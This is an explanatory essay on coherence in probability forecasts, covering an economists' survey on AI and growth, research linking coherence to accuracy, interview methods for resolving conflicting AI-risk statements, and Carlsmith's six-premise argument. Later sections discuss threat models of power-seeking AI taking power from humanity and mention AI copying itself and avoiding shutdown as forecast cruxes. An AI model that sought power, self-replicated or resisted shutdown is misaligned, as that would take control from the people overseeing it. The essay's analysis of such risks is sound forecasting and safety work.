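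Each respondent divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. Under rapid progress, it outperforms every freelance programmer and can compress years of research into months or days. Respondents then forecast the American economy around 2030 and 2050, once overall and once for each scenario. For economic growth in either period, a respondent therefore gave seven numbers that must be consistent with each other: three probabilities, three conditional forecasts and one overall forecast.

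### The seven checks

The three probabilities must add up to 100%. Karger and colleagues flagged seven other patterns, which the table lists in the order they used.

| Check | Answers that fail it | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The overall forecast is very far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities | Usually a mistake, but it can be coherent |
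| Range | The overall forecast is below the lowest scenario forecast or above the highest | A strict contradiction, if the three scenarios cover every possibility |
| Scenario order | The forecast for moderate progress is not between the other two | An unusual view |
| Direction | Faster AI progress has the opposite effect from the one that over 85% of respondents expect | An unusual view |
| Timeline | Faster AI progress raises the outcome at one date and lowers it at the other | An unusual view |
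| Size | The forecast is outside set limits, such as −2% to 30% for annual growth | An unusual view |
| Job shares | Unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs add up to more than 100% | Usually a mistake, but it can be coherent |

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many reasonable forecasts may fail these checks, which they used partly to find typing errors. For example, a respondent might expect moderate progress to be best for growth because rapid progress would cause unrest, a danger some economists in the survey mentioned. Her view would be coherent but would fail the check on scenario order. Similarly, someone who expects AI to destroy jobs by 2030 and create them by 2050 would fail the timeline check.

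The check on size can flag people for following the instructions. Respondents were supposed to enter −100% for growth if they thought the question would become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ceased. Someone who thinks rapid progress would probably lead to human extinction by 2045 should enter −100% for that scenario, which is far outside the check's limits.

Job shares are a less obvious case. The employed and unemployed shares of a labour force can't total more than 100%, but respondents gave medians, and medians don't have to add up as the quantities themselves do. Suppose a person thinks AI will shrink one of the three kinds of work by 2050 but has no idea which. She considers these three outcomes equally likely. For simplicity, the outcomes leave out government jobs.

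| Outcome | Unemployed | White-collar | Blue-collar | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shrinks white-collar work | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| AI shrinks blue-collar work | 5% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| AI shrinks service work | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Her median | 5% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 120% |

Her medians add up to 120%, although the numbers in each outcome she considers add up to 100%. If she had given averages instead, a total above 100% would be a strict contradiction.

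### One respondent's growth forecasts

The same property of medians explains why the range check is strict and the weighted-average check is not. Suppose this table shows a respondent's views about annual growth from 2045 to 2049. She would give the two middle columns as her survey answers, and the last column shows the beliefs behind them.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Median growth | Growth rates she considers equally likely |
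|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 2% | 1%, 2% or 3% |
| Moderate | 40% | 2.5% | 1.5%, 2.5% or 3.5% |
| Rapid | 20% | 8% | 4%, 8% or 12% |

Weighting the three medians by their probabilities gives 0.40 × 2% + 0.40 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 8%, or 3.4%. But her overall median is 2.5%, because she gives growth a 40% chance of being 2% or lower and a 53% chance of being 2.5% or lower. The overall median doesn't depend on how high growth would be under rapid progress, so it would still be 2.5% if she expected rapid progress to bring growth of 80%.

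But her overall median can't be higher than 8%. In each scenario, growth has at least an even chance of being 8% or lower, so it must also have at least an even chance overall. By the same reasoning, her overall median can't be lower than 2%. This is true whatever probabilities she gives the scenarios, so the range check doesn't use them. The check does assume that the scenarios cover every possibility, as the survey intended. A respondent who lowered her overall forecast to 1.8% to allow for a world war, but ignored war in all three scenarios, would fail the check because her overall forecast included a risk that her scenario forecasts left out.

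The weighted-average check would pass her 2.5%. As printed, it flags an overall forecast only if its gap from the weighted average is more than five times the forecast. Her gap is 0.9 points, and it would have to exceed 12.5. The 5 may be a misprint for a smaller number. With 5, the check could never flag an overall forecast of 60% for labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one), because the weighted average would have to be more than 300 points away.

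Even this lenient version can flag a coherent forecaster. If she gives rapid progress a 45% chance and expects growth of 30% if it happens and about 2% otherwise, her weighted average is 14.6%. Her overall median could still be 2.2%, because she gives ordinary growth a 55% chance. The gap is 12.4 points, more than five times her median.

Passing both checks is weak evidence of coherence. The respondent in the table could enter 7.5% as her overall forecast and pass both. But she would then need to see at least a 50% chance of growth above 7.5%, and rapid progress can contribute at most 20 percentage points of that. The other 30 would have to come from slow and moderate progress, so she would need to think growth has at least a 37.5% chance of exceeding 7.5% without rapid progress. Growth of 7.5% is nearly twice the 4.06% that the American economy averaged from 1951 to 1973. She could believe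 this, but most people who entered 7.5% would probably withdraw it once they saw what it implied.

A stricter check was possible because respondents also gave a 90th percentile for overall growth, the figure they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. If someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and puts median growth at 8% in that case, her answers imply at least a 10% chance of growth of 8% or more, so her overall 90th percentile must be at least 8%. If she put it at 5%, she would contradict herself but still pass all seven checks, because they use only medians.

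### Revisions and removals

Karger and colleagues emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers had failed a check, to explain the check and list those answers. They invited them to correct misunderstandings and slips, but told them to leave any answer that reflected what they believed. Those who spent substantial time on this received an extra $50. The researchers did not email members of the public, although their forecasts had several of the same problems. After the revisions, the researchers removed only forecasts that still failed the range check.

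The table shows the number of people in each group and their median growth forecasts before and after this process. The first growth forecast in each pair is for 2025 to 2029 and the second for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | People before | People after | Overall growth before | Overall growth after | Growth under rapid progress before | Growth under rapid progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
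| Economists | 69 | 64 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.5%, 3.5% | 3.3%, 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 2.6%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 4.0%, 5.4% | 3.7%, 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.9%, 4.5% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 2.4%, 3.0% | 2.4%, 2.8% | 3.8%, 5.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% |

The overall medians barely moved, and those for rapid progress fell by at most half a point. The individual forecasts could still be unsound, because if some people's mistaken forecasts are too high and others' are too low, removing them can leave the median unchanged.

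About 35% of the public dropped out, compared with 7 to 10% of the other groups. For labour force participation, 44% of the public dropped out. The other groups had been told about their mistakes and paid to reconsider them, so their figures count only the failures that remained. The gap therefore doesn't show that the public was four times as incoherent. The figures also exclude anyone with a missing forecast for either period, so a person who failed in one period counts the same as one who failed in both.

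Even people who are careless rather than irrational will sometimes fail the range check. If someone entered four different growth rates in random order for each of the two periods, the overall forecast would be the highest or lowest of the four half the time, so they would fail the check in at least one period 75% of the time. A failure rate of 35% could therefore arise if a little under half of the public answered at random and everyone else was coherent, or if nearly everyone made occasional slips, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

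People who think AI will hardly affect growth are also more likely to fail this check by accident. If a respondent's scenario forecasts are 2.4%, 2.5% and 2.6%, an error of 0.2 percentage points puts her overall forecast outside that range. Someone whose forecasts run from 2% to 8% has much more room for error.

### Large AI advances and ordinary growth

On average, the economists gave moderate AI progress by 2030 a 47.4% chance and rapid progress 14%, so they thought AI would more likely than not advance a long way by then. Yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% in both periods, barely above the 2.39% of 2021 to 2025. Karger and colleagues call this an "apparent tension".

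Giving moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance contradicts a median growth forecast of 5% or less only if the forecaster is more than about 81% sure that such progress would push growth above 5%, since 0.614 × 0.81 is about 0.50. Few of the economists seem to have been that sure. Even assuming rapid progress, their median growth forecast was only 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. A person who expects growth of 2.3% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid, with probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, has a weighted average forecast of 2.54%.

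The scenarios also describe what AI will be able to do, and respondents read a warning that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, adds that several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none has done so before.

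Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050, because by 2050 companies would have had twenty years to use the AI of 2030. An economist therefore needs a reason besides slow adoption to expect growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s. Many economists gave one, such as an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change. If these would otherwise slow the economy, growth of 2.5% already includes a sizeable contribution from AI. Government and company forecasts typically put long-run growth at about 1.7%.

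An economist whose overall median is 2.5% can still expect an economic explosion under rapid progress, as the respondent who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens shows. An economist's forecast for rapid progress or her 90th percentile is a better guide to whether she takes that possibility seriously, because the median may not reflect it.

Individual economists may still have been incoherent, because the 61.4% and the 2.5% are group figures and the explanations came from many different people. Before respondents answered, the survey told them that an earlier expert panel had, on average, expected 47.9% of its members to choose moderate progress. Some may have copied that figure for the scenarios but based their growth forecasts on their own, more sceptical view of AI.

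### Whether coherent people forecast better

Coherence would be a useful sign of accuracy if it were reliable, because anyone can check it before the event happens. Early studies, published between 1987 and 1994, found no consistent link between the two. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies had too few participants to detect one. The studies also used a measure of accuracy that added up errors in both directions, but a measure of coherence that let errors in opposite directions cancel. Later studies, including one of predictions about the 2011 baseball season, found correlations between coherence and accuracy. Superforecasters also do better than other forecasters on tests of coherence.

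In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 psychology students to give probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Thirty students saw the four statements on each topic mixed in with statements on other topics, and the other 28 saw them one after another.

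The researchers used the answers in two ways. They moved each student's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, and they gave more coherent students more weight in the group's average. Suppose a student gives 70% to Armstrong, 20% to Aldrin and 75% to one or the other. The two separate probabilities add up to 90% instead of 75%, so the nearest coherent set is 65%, 15% and 80%. The correct answer is Armstrong, so the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.1925 to 0.185. De Finetti's theorem, which also supports the accuracy argument for coherence, guarantees that this sum will fall, but not that every answer will improve. Her answer about Armstrong got worse, going from 70% to 65%.

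Giving coherent people more weight has no such guarantee, because it works only if they also tend to know more. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting by coherence made the group's average more accurate than weighting everyone equally. An earlier study, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), addressed the problem that even experts may be incoherent or leave questions unanswered. According to Collins and colleagues, coherence weighting has improved group forecasts of sport, the economy and American presidential elections.

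How much extra weight to give coherent forecasters is a matter of judgement. Collins and colleagues tested several formulas, including one in which a person's weight shrinks exponentially with the distance between her probabilities and the nearest coherent set. If a coherent forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, and another who is as incoherent as the student in the moon example gives it 60%, their unweighted average is 40%. The weighted average is about 39% with the mildest setting that Collins and colleagues tried, 32% with the middle one and 20% with the most severe. The most severe setting gives the second forecaster almost no weight because of a mistake that may have nothing to do with her reasons for worrying about AI.

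In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just been trained in a standard method of weighing competing hypotheses with others from the same cohort who had not. Collins and colleagues list this experiment among those in which making people's probabilities coherent improved accuracy. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan and colleagues tested several ways of weighting judgements by their coherence, using forecasts and general-knowledge questions. Participants gave some probabilities directly, and others were derived from their judgements of how much more likely one thing was than another.

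Collins and colleagues reanalysed the moon-landing experiment along with others that had 2,858 participants, and suggest two reasons why coherence can correlate with accuracy. In some tasks, the right answer is calculated from given statistics, so a person who breaks the rules of probability must get something wrong. In others, coherence is a sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers about him and Aldrin without trying, while one who is guessing may answer differently each time.

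Coherence stops being a clue to accuracy when it is too easy to achieve. If related questions appear together, someone who knows nothing about the subject can still make her answers add up. Collins and colleagues found that weighting by coherence helps less in these conditions and sometimes makes the group's average worse, especially when the weighting is severe. They also found that coherence on one task does little to predict accuracy on another. In the survey of economists, experts were invited to correct their inconsistencies. An expert who passes the range check only after an email about it has improved her answers, but passing is then weak evidence that she understands the economics of AI.

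### Tests of forecasting skill

In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, to measure coherence as a general skill, because no good stand-alone measure existed. In their 2021 talk *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho listed coherence, general intelligence and a tendency to revise beliefs in small steps as predictors of accuracy, but said that past accuracy consistently predicts future accuracy better than any of them.

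*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team that includes Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock of the economists' survey, describes a one-hour test. In one version of the preprint, the whole test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a commentary on the blog Telling the Future, the useful tasks include recognising patterns and applying decision rules as well as reasoning about probability, so the result doesn't show how well coherence alone would predict accuracy.

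### Consistency and accuracy in language models

Language models are easier to study than people, who would tire of answering thousands of related questions. Paleka and colleagues, whose ten rules and arbitrage metric appeared earlier, also compared models' consistency with their accuracy. They tested eight models from 2024 in different set-ups, on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions were resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

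The table shows the correlation between models' violations of a rule and their Brier scores. Since a higher Brier score is worse, a correlation near 1 means that the less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bounds on "and" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
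| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Weighted average | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Bounds on "or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Fewer violations of the chain rule correlated strongly with better accuracy on both sets of questions. The same was true of the negation rule on one set, but on the other the more consistent models were somewhat less accurate. The correlation also depended on how violations were measured. For the weighted-average rule on the website questions, it rose from 0.20 to 0.77 with a second measure, which is based on how far the answers depart from what random sampling would produce.

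Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a standard exam of college subjects also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for all ten consistency rules together were only slightly higher. Consistency may therefore be mostly another measure of general ability, although the chain rule predicted Brier scores much better than the exam did.

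Even fairly capable models often broke the rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks and 18 to 27% of the consequence checks.

Even if inconsistency goes with inaccuracy, correcting it may not improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting the answers of a small model, GPT-4o mini. Their program asked it a question and some logically related ones, found the nearest coherent answers as measured by the arbitrage metric, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The model became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

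The moon example suggests why. Correcting a set of answers improves its total score, but the program returned only one answer from each set, and that one can get worse. Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and the weighted average. Someone can learn to pass particular checks without learning anything about the world. The same applies to a person who only adjusts her P(doom) until it fits her other figures.

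### Forecasts that resolve decades from now

All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers were already known or became known fairly soon. Nobody can yet check whether coherent people are better at forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100, and there is reason to doubt it. Coherence can be a clue to knowledge only where some people know more than others. Some students know who first walked on the moon and others don't, but perhaps nobody knows much about the long-run effects of AI. If so, coherent answers may show only that a person is careful with numbers.

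People who forecast the distant future can also share a mistaken assumption, and checking their forecasts against the rules of probability won't reveal it. In the survey of economists, similar proportions of superforecasters and AI experts dropped out (8% and 10%), but their median forecasts for growth under rapid progress in the late 2040s were 4% and 5.3%. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one group's forecast over the other's.

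Medium-term questions will provide some evidence on whether consistency predicts accuracy. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can measure a model's consistency now and its accuracy once they resolve. The survey of economists allows an earlier test, because respondents also forecast American unemployment and inflation for March 2026. Researchers could check whether people who passed the range check on their first attempt made more accurate forecasts for March than people who failed it. They could repeat the comparison in 2030 with the growth forecasts.

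## Finding and resolving conflicts in interviews and published statements

People rarely state the event, deadline and condition of an AI forecast in one sentence. An interviewer who compares only the wording of their statements will therefore find some false conflicts and miss some real ones. Checking for conflicts carefully takes eight steps.

1. Collect the person's statements word for word, with the date, the place and the question that prompted each one.
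2. Restate each statement with its event, deadline, condition and kind of estimate, leaving a blank wherever she didn't specify one.
3. Group the statements about linked events, such as a treaty and the catastrophe it might prevent.
4. Ask her to fill in the blanks and to put numbers on words such as "likely".
5. Apply the rules of probability to each group.
6. Look for a reasonable reading that removes any conflict, and ask her whether it is what she meant.
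7. Show her the statements that still conflict, side by side, with the arithmetic.
8. Record what she changes, what she keeps, her reasons and the date.

The interviewer should ask for missing numbers before mentioning any conflict, because someone who knows which answer would make her statements consistent can give that answer. Even a rough number helps. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire about a report the foundation published on AI risk, asks reviewers to prefer rough probabilities to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely".

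An interviewer who supplies a number the speaker didn't give may badly distort the speaker's view. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and its data at first listed 0.01% as one reviewer's answer to several questions. Carlsmith writes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he read the review and thought its answers were closer to "less than .5%", "well below .5%" or no answer at all. If the reviewer had 0.4% in mind, the first version of the data understated the estimate by a factor of forty.

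### A worked interview

Ines, a fictional policy analyst, made six statements about AI in September 2026. The last column shows what she said she meant when the interviewer asked her to fill in the blanks.

| Source | Statement | Restated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, 3 September | "My P(doom) is 30%" | 30% for extinction or permanent loss of control to AI by 2100, all things considered |
| Podcast, 8 September | "A binding AI treaty by 2035 is very likely" | 80% that the United States and China sign one by the end of 2035 |
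| Podcast, 8 September | "With a treaty, the risk is 5%" | 5% for the same catastrophe by 2100, if they sign by the end of 2035 |
| Newspaper profile, 10 September | "She puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 3%" | 3% for the same catastrophe by the end of 2031 |
| Newsletter, 15 September | "We'll probably have AGI by 2040" | 65% for AGI by the end of 2040 |
| Newsletter, 15 September | "I'd be amazed if AI took my job before I retire in 2045" | 10% that her employer replaces her with AI by the end of 2045 |

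The 30% from the panel and the 3% from the newspaper appear to conflict. But the reporter had asked about the next five years and left the question out of the profile. Any catastrophe by 2031 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so a person can consistently give a lower probability for 2031 than for 2100.

The two newsletter statements conflict if one assumes that employers would quickly replace analysts with AGI. Ines gives AGI by 2040 a 65% chance and losing her job to AI by 2045 only a 10% chance. To be consistent, she must put the probability that AGI by 2040 would cost her the job by 2045 at no more than 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. She rejects the assumption about employers because the ministers she advises want a person they can question. She puts the probability at 12%, so her figures are compatible.

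The panel figure and the two podcast figures are a strict contradiction, although any two of the three are compatible. She gave an 80% chance of a treaty and a 5% chance of catastrophe if there is one, which together contribute 4 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe. The 20% of cases without a treaty can add at most 20 points, even if they all end in catastrophe. Her overall figure can therefore be no higher than 24%, but she gave 30%.

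The interviewer asks whether she had different treaties or different catastrophes in mind, and she says she didn't. When asked for the chance of catastrophe without a treaty, she says 40%, which makes the overall chance 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40%, or 12%. Seeing the figures together, she realises that her 5% assumed every country would obey the treaty, so she raises it to 25% to allow for cheating. The overall chance is then 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 40%, or 28%, which she adopts in place of her original 30%. The record should show both changes, her reason, and that she kept her 80% chance of a treaty.

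### Why placing claims side by side works

Ines gave her 30% figure on a panel about disasters and her other two figures on a podcast about diplomacy, and she had no reason in either conversation to think of the other. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that a person's beliefs are fragmented, meaning that different beliefs guide the person in different settings.

David Lewis gave the best-known example of inconsistent beliefs in 1982, from his own life in Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis might have acted on these beliefs. Asked to point north, he would have pointed across Nassau Street when walking along it, and along the track when on the train. To get from one to the other, he would have set off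 at right angles to whichever he was on, as if the two were parallel. A single consistent map could explain any two of these habits, but not all three.

People can also fail to use a belief they clearly have. Egan describes a friend who went upstairs to check email on a computer after a power cut had turned off the television. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, links such lapses to research on memory. Long-term memory holds too much for anyone to search all of it, so people overlook connections between things they have stored separately.

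Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one person's mind by several sets of credences, each coherent and each tied to a type of situation. In their example, someone who can spell "dreamt" can't think of it when a crossword needs a word ending in "mt", but would recognise it at once if somebody mentioned it. On this model, Ines has one set of credences for talking about disasters and another for talking about diplomacy. Showing her the three figures together puts her in a new situation where she can draw on both sets.

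Elga and Rayo also show why people miss conflicts that take several steps to find. A chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that isn't obvious, so a person who would accept every step may never have drawn the conclusion. An interviewer should therefore show the calculation one step at a time.

The wording of a question can also determine which beliefs come to mind. In Egan's example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Similarly, an analyst asked what could reduce AI risk might not mention treaties, but immediately agree that one would help when asked about them. Her not mentioning treaties isn't evidence that she thinks they are useless.

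Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the term "fragment", as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological. If so, saying that a person's beliefs are fragmented may only restate that she answers differently in different settings. Elga and Rayo don't claim that the sets of credences they describe correspond to separate parts of the mind. The advice to compare statements side by side depends only on the observation that people often fail to connect what they know.

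Lai goes further and concludes that ordinary people aren't required to be consistent across all their beliefs, because that requirement assumes their beliefs form a unified whole. If Lai is right, Ines may have done nothing irrational before the interview. But her three figures still couldn't all be right, and a government that relied on all three would be planning for an impossible combination.

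### When the author cannot be asked

A reader checking a published essay often lacks some of the figures needed to test for a conflict, but can work out what they would have to be for one to exist. If Ines had never put a number on "very likely", for instance, her podcast remarks would contradict her 30% only if the phrase meant more than about 74%. At 65%, her overall figure could be as high as 38%, which is consistent with her 30%. A fair critic would report that threshold and not accuse her of a contradiction.

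The critic should look for the original recording or an earlier edition, since a newspaper may have dropped the interviewer's question and an author may have updated the text. Bridging premises, which the critic adds to derive a conflict from the person's statements, need particular care because the person isn't there to say whether she accepts them. If two readings of a statement are equally natural and only one produces a conflict, the critic should give both.

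A single text can contain estimates from different dates, as Carlsmith's report does. Its abstract puts the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a note added in May 2022 says his estimate has risen to more than 10%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because he changed his mind between them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reached the 5% by dividing the argument for catastrophe into six premises about what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. The table compares his credences with the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the running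 product is the chance that all the premises so far are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
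| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

In the breakdown, the two sides give similar chances of a trillion-dollar disaster, 13.5% and 10.4%, but the superforecasters think such a disaster is far less likely to end in humanity losing power. They also doubt that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, a question that Carlsmith considers largely ethical.

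Carlsmith estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of his premises, and he warns against taking the result too seriously. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise. The result ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

His report doesn't attribute the later rise above 10% to any particular premise, but raising only the first, second, fourth or sixth premise, even to 100%, would not double the product. Raising either of the two 40% premises to about 78% would be enough. If he didn't do that, he must have raised several premises or given more weight to routes outside the six.

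His appendix repeats the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is his probability that safe systems are much harder to build, whether or not incentives are strong. Combined with his original 80% and 40%, it implies a 15% chance of this if incentives are weak, by the weighted-average rule (0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%). That fits his explanation that people would be less tempted to use dangerous systems if incentives were weak.

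Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives 4.55%, slightly less than the 5.14% from the six. Taken exactly, these figures break the consequence rule, because any future in which all six premises hold also satisfies the three. But Carlsmith rounds both products to about 5%, and raising the last of the three from 20% to 23% would remove the conflict. Calling this a contradiction in his beliefs would treat rough numbers as exact.

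### Comparing the product with a direct answer

The superforecasters also estimated the chance that all six premises are true. Their median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% you get by multiplying their answers on the individual premises. If one person had given all seven answers, she would have contradicted herself. To keep the 1% and her other answers, she would have to raise her credence that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power from 5% to about 24%.

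But these are medians, which can break the chain rule and the other rules even when each forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the median of the three products is 9%. Checking whether any forecaster was incoherent requires the individual answers. The survey included a question about whether forecasters' products differed from the estimates they would have given directly.

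An interviewer can ask a person how likely each premise in an argument for AI catastrophe is, assuming the earlier premises are true, then compare the product of those probabilities with the person's answer to a direct question. If the direct question is about all the premises being true, the answer should match the product. If it is about catastrophe by any route, the answer can be higher than the product but not lower.

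The superforecasters' answers contain another apparent conflict. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then. Carlsmith notes that the figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether that difference is large enough to justify the gap. An APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that bring power, so one could exist long before AI matches humans at nearly everything.

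### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give an estimate that is too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and badly underestimated his chances. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's reasons. When people estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, or don't adjust far enough when they try. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look unlikely.

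Forgetting the earlier stages can cause a large error. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that the world will manage AI badly. If it does, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard alone then has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three gives a 12.5% chance that all fail. The right answer is 0.50 × 0.90³ + 0.50 × 0.10³, or 36.5%. After the first safeguard fails, she should think it more likely that the world is managing AI badly, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%.

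Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares fears that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which gave 77% for all three together, and he got about 69% for all six. The results are compatible because the longer list is more demanding, but he suspected that he too had set the later steps too low.

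Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, and got a probability of about 95%. Soares replies that this version can't correct the bias. It predicts survival if any one premise of the case for catastrophe fails, so moderate uncertainty about each premise now raises the estimate. He says a fairer test would list things that must all go right. For example, if survival requires twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community, someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three.

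He also argues that some predictions do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should directly estimate the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. A direct estimate can hide how much a claim requires, and a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the proportions of people who complete each step towards a purchase, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses have records of each step, and there are no such records for AI systems seizing power.

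Listing many alternative routes can cause the opposite error, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If six independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 47%. If the person chose 10% only because smaller numbers felt overconfident, the total is far too high. A large gap between a product and a direct answer is a reason to re-examine both, because neither is automatically more accurate.

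### Structured questioning between opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a more demanding kind of questioning in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

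The main task for the sceptics and the concerned was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger issue. Most had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned would become less worried if it was no.

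The two groups' forecasts barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussions. Resolving one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The exercise was better at showing what each group believed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned. The sceptics' two answers conflict only if AI that capable would soon replace humans in that role. Some sceptics gave reasons to doubt this, such as the importance of physical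 abilities and a long tail of tasks that would still need people.

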